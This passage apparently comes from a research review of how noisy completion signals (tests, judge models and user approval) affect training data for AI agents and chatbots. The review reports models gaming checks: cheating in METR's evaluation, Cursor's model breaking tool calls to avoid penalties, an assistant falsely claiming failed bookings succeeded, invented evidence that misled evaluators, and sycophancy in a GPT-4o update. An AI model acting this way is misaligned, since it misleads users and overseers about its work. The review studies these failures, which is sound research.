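| Domain | Runs that failed | Failed runs that claim success | Precision of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 89% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 88% |
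| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | over 99% |

The precision is high mainly because these agents usually succeed. At the airline domain's false-positive rate, an agent that succeeded only 30% of the time would have a precision of about 49%. False claims may have been so rare in the telecom tasks because a simulated user can check the result independently, but this is only one domain.

Advani also asked five judge models to distinguish successful runs from failed runs that claimed success. Given one of each, the best setup would rank the successful run higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise this figure. The judges gave higher scores to runs with confident closing language, whether or not the task was complete. This test leaves out failures that the agent admits, which are easier to spot, so a judge that does badly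 on it may still be reasonably accurate on ordinary runs.

A simple classifier based on word patterns did much better, ranking the successful run higher 83% of the time on tasks it had not trained on. But it relies on the wording of a run, which training can easily change, so it may be more useful for monitoring a finished agent than for choosing training data.

A judge can also fail because it isn't shown the relevant steps. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, introduced faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge read only the user's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that did not change the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it read was the same, so its Youden index for those faults was zero.

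When instructed to check each step, the same model flagged all of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. Real tasks are less tidy than a scripted support desk, so this result is probably close to the best case.

### False positives from more capable models

A model that gets better at a task may also get better at passing the check without doing the task. The clearest sign of this comes from METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids.

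| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust, but for a training filter, the difference between the first and last rows matters more than the exact values. A filter that accepted every run that passed the tests would count the cheating runs as successes. These errors would also be concentrated on the hardest work. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several long tasks, so training on the accepted runs from those tasks would teach the model only how to cheat.

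METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Greater ability is one plausible reason, but METR notes that cheating also depends on the model's tendencies and the wording of the instructions. The count excludes any cheating METR missed.

The maintainers' reviews give weaker evidence of the same trend. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions grew by about 9.6 points a year as newer models came out. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the increase fell to 4.1 points a year and could easily have been due to chance.

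### Agents trained on runs that pass tests

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested training on a teacher's runs and on the model's own. Each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks, drawn from 11 Python projects, has tests that determine whether a run succeeded. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on 491 passing runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 32-billion-parameter version's score rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a separate selection of 300 issues.

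The fine-tuned model then attempted every SWE-Gym task six times and produced 868 passing runs. The original model, retrained on these and the 491 teacher runs, scored only 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite. Adding the model's own successes removed more than half of the gain from training on the teacher runs alone.

False positives could be part of the reason. Only 5.9% of the model's 14,628 attempts passed, so even a low false-positive rate would make a large share of the accepted runs wrong. If the tests accepted every successful run and 2% of the failed ones, about a third of the 868 accepted runs would be wrong. But the experiment didn't include a cleaner filter for comparison, and other causes are just as plausible. The model's own successes probably came from the easier tasks, and they outnumbered the teacher's runs. Pan, Wang and colleagues suggest that a stronger starting model or a more advanced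 training method might have worked.

The low pass rate also means that the tests can't have accepted much more than 6% of the bad runs, unless they rejected many good ones. METR's reviews imply a rate of 35–44%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the standard of success were different, but it fits the idea that a weak agent's failures are usually obvious, while a stronger agent's failures are more often good enough to pass.

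Self-training did slightly better with MoatlessTools, agent software that guides the model through a fixed series of stages. The researchers sampled 30 runs for each of 230 easier tasks, trained the model on the runs that passed, and repeated the process. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Lite.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 32B | 19.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

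The larger model's gain was two more issues out of 300. For the smaller model, the share of attempts that changed no code fell from 56.3% to 23.3%. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from submitting a patch more often, which a model could learn even from data selected by a very noisy filter. The researchers found that keeping at most two runs per task worked slightly better than keeping all of them, because it stopped easy tasks from dominating the data.

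All these scores come from the same kind of tests that filtered the training data. If an agent had learned to write patches that pass the tests but that no maintainer would accept, its score would still have gone up.

Later projects have also used a stronger model as the teacher. *SWE-smith* (2025) fine-tunes a smaller model on an expert model's runs that pass the tests. To exclude lucky successes, *ClawTrack* (2026) keeps a run only if the outcome is correct and a judge model gives the steps an average score of at least 0.65. This second condition should raise precision, as long as the judge does not miss the same errors as the tests.

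### Agents trained on runs that a judge accepts

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, replaced the tests with judge models. They first checked several judges against more reliable verdicts. On Android phone tasks, the three strongest judges agreed with humans on 89.8% to 92.9% of runs. On WebArena, the same judges agreed with the benchmark's rules on 74.4% to 82.1% of runs.

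Agreement can be a misleading measure when most runs fail. The WebArena agent succeeded only 15.6% of the time by those rules, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with them 84.4% of the time. That is more often than the best real judge, yet such a filter would have left no runs to train on. Lù and colleagues later found that the rules reject many successful runs, so some of the disagreements were probably not judge errors.

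In the training experiments, the researchers had agents attempt phone tasks and used a judge to rate each step. They then fine-tuned each agent only on the steps rated as helpful. They also trained a second version of each agent on its own attempts without filtering. The Android results for trained agents are averages over three training runs.

| | iPhone tasks completed (of 52) | Android tasks completed (of 96) |
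|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 15 |
| Trained on all of its own runs | 11 | 18.9 |
| Trained on steps the judge accepted | 14 | 26.0 |

The unfiltered agent gained half as much as the filtered one on the iPhone tasks and about a third as much on the Android tasks, so the total gain overstates the judge's contribution. The iPhone result is uncertain because the two agents differ by only three tasks. The Android difference of about seven tasks is much larger than the variation between training runs.

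In a random sample of 50 steps from the iPhone runs, humans agreed with the judge on 43. Rating each step may also have helped, because a failed run can still contribute its useful steps. But no agent trained on steps selected by humans, so it's impossible to tell how much the judge's errors reduced the gains. The experiment also covered only one round of training, on agents that were still far from completing most of their tasks.

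### What each kind of error would teach an agent

The false positives from an incomplete check all contain mistakes that the check doesn't cover. For example, a patch may fix the reported case but break something untested. The closest experiment is the near-miss filter that Egashira and colleagues applied to arithmetic, and an agent's gains might level off as their models' gains did.

Over-specific checks mostly cause false negatives, and they can remove a whole task from the training data. In SWE-bench Verified, over-specific checks were common among the hard problems, so a filter built on them would shift training towards easy ones. Programmers who audited model-written unit tests for Gureja and colleagues also found many that rejected working code.

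A strict check of the final state rejects a run that completed nine of ten steps, so the useful steps are lost. A lenient judge may accept the same run and teach the agent to stop early, as with the cereal left in the shopping cart. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) therefore divides computer tasks into subgoals and has judges mark which steps make progress towards each one. A developer could then keep the useful steps without treating the whole run as a success, much as Pan, Zhang and colleagues did with their phone agents.

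Side effects are the hardest to filter out because most completion signals don't detect them. An agent can finish its task and also delete a file, buy something the user didn't ask for or skip a required check. Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, report that 27% to 78% of successes on the original tau-bench broke a procedural rule.

Judge models don't yet detect side effects reliably. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects in the study by Lù and colleagues, it was right only about 7% of the time. The newer language models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* scored 27–34% on F1, which combines precision with the share of side effects found. The same models scored 84–90% at detecting agents that repeat themselves.

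A filter that ignores side effects can make them more common. Suppose an agent skips a confirmation step in 10% of its runs, and those runs complete the task 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Even if the filter checked task completion perfectly, about 14% of the runs it accepted would skip the step. That share would keep growing in later rounds as long as skipping the step made success more likely.

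## User acceptance: ratings, accepted suggestions and continued use

Unlike a test suite, a user has no written standard for judging an answer, and may approve of it because it worked, was friendly or looked right at a glance. Developers want to train on user approval anyway, because it is free and available for tasks that have no tests.

Several different signals count as acceptance, and each has its own errors.

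| Signal | Why users accept wrong answers | Why users reject right answers | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji | Agreeable tone, flaws they can't see | Justified refusals, unwelcome facts | Almost everyone, because few people rate |
| Accepted code suggestion | Haste, or a plan to fix it later | Interruption, or a different approach in mind | Developers who switched suggestions off |
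| Merged or surviving code | Nobody has run or reread it | House style, or a new feature replaced it | Changes that nobody reviewed |
| Complaint in the next message | They don't notice the error | Taste, or a request that changed | People who gave up and left |
| Silence or continued use | They trust the answer and don't check | They got what they needed and left | Anyone whose reason for leaving is unknown |

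### Ratings and complaints

Users rarely rate responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot gave a "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. The reactions clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation.

A filter that kept only messages that received a reaction would reject nearly every right answer. Random false negatives did little harm in Zhou and colleagues' programming experiments, but these would depend on the type of conversation and so change the mix of training data. Suppose a tenth of messages come from emotional conversations and receive a reaction 0.7% of the time, while the rest receive one 0.033% of the time. The overall rate would still be about 0.1%, but about 70% of the training set would come from emotional conversations.

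Comments in the conversation itself are more common. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied logs from LMSYS, where people compare anonymous models, and WildChat, where people got free access to a chatbot for sharing their conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rarely gave praise and sometimes praised the wrong thing. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from users encouraging a model to ignore its safety rules.

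Finding the feedback in conversations also introduces errors, on top of the users' own. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every user message in a conversation, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback.

Liu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to favour replies that drew praise and avoid replies that drew complaints. They used KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. The last row of the table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random WildChat prompts. A judge model scored the answers on both benchmarks. WildBench has the longer and harder questions.

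| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints, LMSYS | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| Praise and complaints, WildChat | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |

Neither Vicuna nor Mistral trained on its own answers. Vicuna, already a capable chat model, gained almost nothing on the easier benchmark and got worse on the harder one. Mistral improved, but its scores started so low that it may mostly have learned how to hold a conversation. Its largest gain from feedback came with WildChat, where GPT models wrote the replies, so the quality of those replies could explain more of the gain than the users' feedback does.

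*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) defends user complaints as a source of information. In its experiments, models revised responses that real users had complained about. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and in 70% when it didn't. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the model that judged the revisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24).

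Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that when only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the issue, a strong judge model preferred that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. This affects how to read Liu and colleagues' results, because experiments that score models with a judge may miss some of what the models learn from users. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revised replies and did not test training on them.

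They also found that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. In their example of one that should not, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe answered the question as asked, so a filter that marks an answer wrong whenever the user complains would discard many good answers.

### Agreement and silence

Users' agreement can be a worse filter than random selection when questions are hard. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a model's answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 67.2% of right answers and 78.2% of wrong ones, which gives a Youden index of −0.11. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, and they warn against generalising from the result. But developers are also least likely to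 have another way to check answers when questions are hard.

The absence of follow-up questions is also a weak sign that an answer was right. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that people asked a follow-up question after 29.2% of an assistant's wrong answers and 34.4% of its right ones. They also spent less time on questions where the assistant was wrong and felt more confident in their own final answers. In this setting, a developer who treated the absence of further questions as a sign of success would slightly favour wrong answers.

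The most informative figures separate whether the assistant was right from whether it agreed with the user. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real users with Luna, a model that simulated users. A judge model decided who was right.

| Assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the user, rightly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
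| Disagrees with the user, wrongly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agrees with the user, rightly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agrees with the user, wrongly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

If a developer counts every reply without pushback as accepted, the same users provide a moderately useful filter when they are right and a harmful one when they are wrong. When the user is right, correct replies agree with the user, and the filter accepts 92.8% of them and 76.2% of incorrect replies, for a Youden index of 0.17. When the user is wrong, correct replies disagree, and the filter accepts 80.7% of them and 87.8% of the replies that wrongly agree, for an index of −0.07.

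The effect of an index even as close to zero as −0.07 compounds over repeated rounds. In the odds model, an assistant that corrects mistaken users half the time would do so only about 30% of the time after ten rounds. The calculation assumes that the rates stay fixed and that the conversations behind them are otherwise comparable. The analysis was exploratory, and a second judge model's labels agreed only moderately with the first's. On 150 replies that disagreed with the user, those labels showed real users pushing back almost twice as often when the assistant was wrong (27% against 14%).

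The simulated users behaved quite differently and often disputed replies that endorsed the position they were meant to hold. An experiment with simulated users may therefore make feedback look like a better filter for correctness than it is.

### Accepted and surviving code

Code editors record when a programmer accepts a suggestion, but programmers often accept first and check afterwards. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) therefore recommends counting the suggestions that are still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) reports that GitHub Copilot already recorded whether accepted code was unchanged, or mostly unchanged, after 30 seconds and at intervals up to 600 seconds.

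The definition of acceptance changes what a developer would train on:

- *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that Meta's engineers accepted 22% of suggestions, counting only those that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds.
- *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls the initial acceptance rate misleading. It counts a suggestion only if the user keeps it and edits less than half of it, which gives a rate of 49.1%.
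- In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), users kept 39% of the suggested lines of code in a first task, 58% in a second and 66% in a third. The study suggests that growing confidence in the tool may explain the rise, though the tasks also differed.

If confidence does raise retention, the filter becomes more lenient as people get used to the tool, even if the suggestions stay the same.

Acceptance also depends on the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers and projects with a history of accepting them. Suppose one developer accepts 40% of suggestions and a more careful colleague accepts 10%. If both see the same number of suggestions and the model is trained on the accepted ones, the first developer supplies 80% of the training data. Whoever trains the model could limit this imbalance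 by capping the number of examples per person, much as Singh and colleagues capped the number of answers per problem.

Code that survives for months seems like stronger evidence, but its survival depends heavily on the project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from merged changes in 215 open-source projects and found that people did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared different ways of measuring survival. For code by the autonomous agent Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found earlier modification when they treated each line as independent, but only 3 did after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Thousands of surviving lines from one project with little activity may therefore provide only a few independent judgments for training.

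Whether code survives also depends on more than its correctness. Sawada and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found that developers most often modified AI-generated files to extend features, so correct code also gets replaced. Buggy code can survive if nobody runs it. Merging is a stricter test because a maintainer has to approve the change, and METR found that maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests. But rejection doesn't always reflect the quality of the code. Ehsani and colleagues, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that unmerged changes by agents were larger and failed automated checks more often, but that some were rejected for social and organisational reasons.

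### Training on human approval

The main controlled experiment with real people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), though newer models have long surpassed the ones it used. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes people worse at spotting mistakes. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs for APPS problems.

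Collecting human verdicts throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the questions, they trained one reward model on human verdicts about similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two replies. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

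Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
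|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. In answering the questions, the trained model argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test.

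The evaluators don't seem to have become careless, since on programming tasks they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model improved at the tasks and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the view that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

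A developer who measured these reviewers' error rates before training would have considerably underestimated their error rates afterward. Adding more reviewers might not have solved the problem, since 71% to 90% of individual reviewers, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after training.

### When a few users reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied errors that depend on the user. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and politics.

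In the booking task, the assistant's booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to dislike hearing about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy task, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and still behaved well with the others. Hints in the conversations about each user's character allowed the model to tell the groups apart.

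An average error rate almost completely hides this problem. Suppose 98% of users accept every good answer and reject every bad one, and 2% do the reverse. Over all users, the filter accepts 98% of good answers and 2% of bad ones, which gives an excellent Youden index of 0.96. But for the 2%, the index is −1. If the model can recognise those users, their feedback acts in training like a separate set of problems with a filter that is always wrong.

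Using GPT-4o-mini as a second filter to remove training conversations it classified as harmful often reduced the bad behaviour. But in the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead began talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in standard safety data reduced the harm only slightly, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training set. General tests for flattery and toxicity mostly did not detect the problem.

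These results come from online-style training that also makes disliked replies less likely. Preliminary experiments with a variant of expert iteration, a method close to filtered self-training, gave similar results, so the effect probably doesn't depend on penalizing disliked replies. The users are a larger source of uncertainty, because Williams and colleagues instructed a model to play people whose feedback could be exploited. They consider it plausible that a small minority of real users resembles these simulated people, but the experiment can't measure how large that minority is.

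### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on user approval and tested it with real users. They trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's messages to predict which would receive a Love reaction, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. At each step, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote four replies to a prompt and was trained on one selected from them, so the method is closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning than most of the reinforcement-learning experiments are. They compared three versions, each on at least a million live prompts.

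| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 10 to 12.8 reactions per 10,000 messages. The new replies were more cheerful, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who hadn't finished.

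Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction in the training data. In the odds model, that preference would raise their share from 0.72% to 2.8% in two rounds and about 19% in five. Meta's training was more complicated, so the match at two rounds is a coincidence, but a phrase can spread even if users don't approve of it every time.

The reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely like being refused. Removing such examples from its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

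The researchers measured Love reactions directly. They based their claim that these reactions indicate satisfaction on a positive correlation between how many new users gave and whether those users were still active in the second week. They used another reward model to score helpfulness and did not report any measure of the answers' correctness.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

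The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that this and other changes, including memory changes and fresher training data, may each have contributed to the flattery. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

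OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy can only be inferred. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive results.

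The live trial was a poor safeguard because OpenAI's trials also use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training teaches a model to exploit an error in those ratings, its score in the trial goes up.

### Cursor's completion and agent models

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on what users do with its models' output. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward for the editor's suggestions: 0.75 if the user accepts, −0.25 if the user rejects, and 0 if the model shows nothing. With acceptance probability p, the expected reward of showing a suggestion is

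0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent whenever p is below 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes account of factors such as the length of the suggestion.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% for the same amount of typing. Most of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That is useful to someone trying to concentrate, but it is weak evidence of whether the accepted code was correct, which Cursor doesn't report.

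In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, its agent model, which can edit files and run commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error.

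It also reports two failures:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model began to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the model's edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

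Cursor measured the behaviour, but its claims about the model's motives, such as that it broke tool calls "deliberately", are interpretation. Broken tool calls should matter less in offline training, where a discarded example brings no reward and the model doesn't benefit from avoiding a penalty. The excessive clarifying questions could carry over if a developer counts silence as acceptance, because a question gives the user no faulty code to complain about.

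Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on real users than on a simulated benchmark, and that each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users notice, such as an agent that stops editing. It is less reassuring for mistakes like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after training.

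### How close the experiments come to real users

Users' errors depend on the content of the answer, so the experiments with random errors can't serve as a guide. The nearest comparison is Egashira and colleagues' "Certainly" filter, which led to a plateau but still accepted every correct answer. Mistaken users are a harder case because they seem to accept replies that wrongly agree with them more often than correct ones.

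Many users also make the same errors, so collecting more ratings won't average those errors out, as with the wrong majority votes in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. But users have some independent knowledge and would notice if a model collapsed to a single meaningless answer. It is more plausible that the model would gradually drift towards answers that only seem good, which fits Meta's results.

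Wen and colleagues come closest to showing how error rates change as a model learns, but they measured those rates only before and after training, with a fixed reward. Cursor's loop collects new user verdicts every few hours, which could correct some errors and reinforce others, but the company doesn't publish separate false-positive and false-negative rates.

The effect of who responds is the least tested. Williams and colleagues varied what different users reward, and Han and colleagues trained on a signal that almost nobody gives, but neither experiment isolates the effect of missing responses. Isolating it would require correct labels for both the conversations users rated and the ones they ignored.

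None of these experiments uses real users' acceptance to filter several rounds of offline self-training while also checking correctness independently and including a clean-filter run for comparison. Meta's experiment is the closest in its training method and use of real users, but it has neither the independent check nor the clean-filter run. Wen and colleagues' experiment has both, but its reward only imitates human approval.
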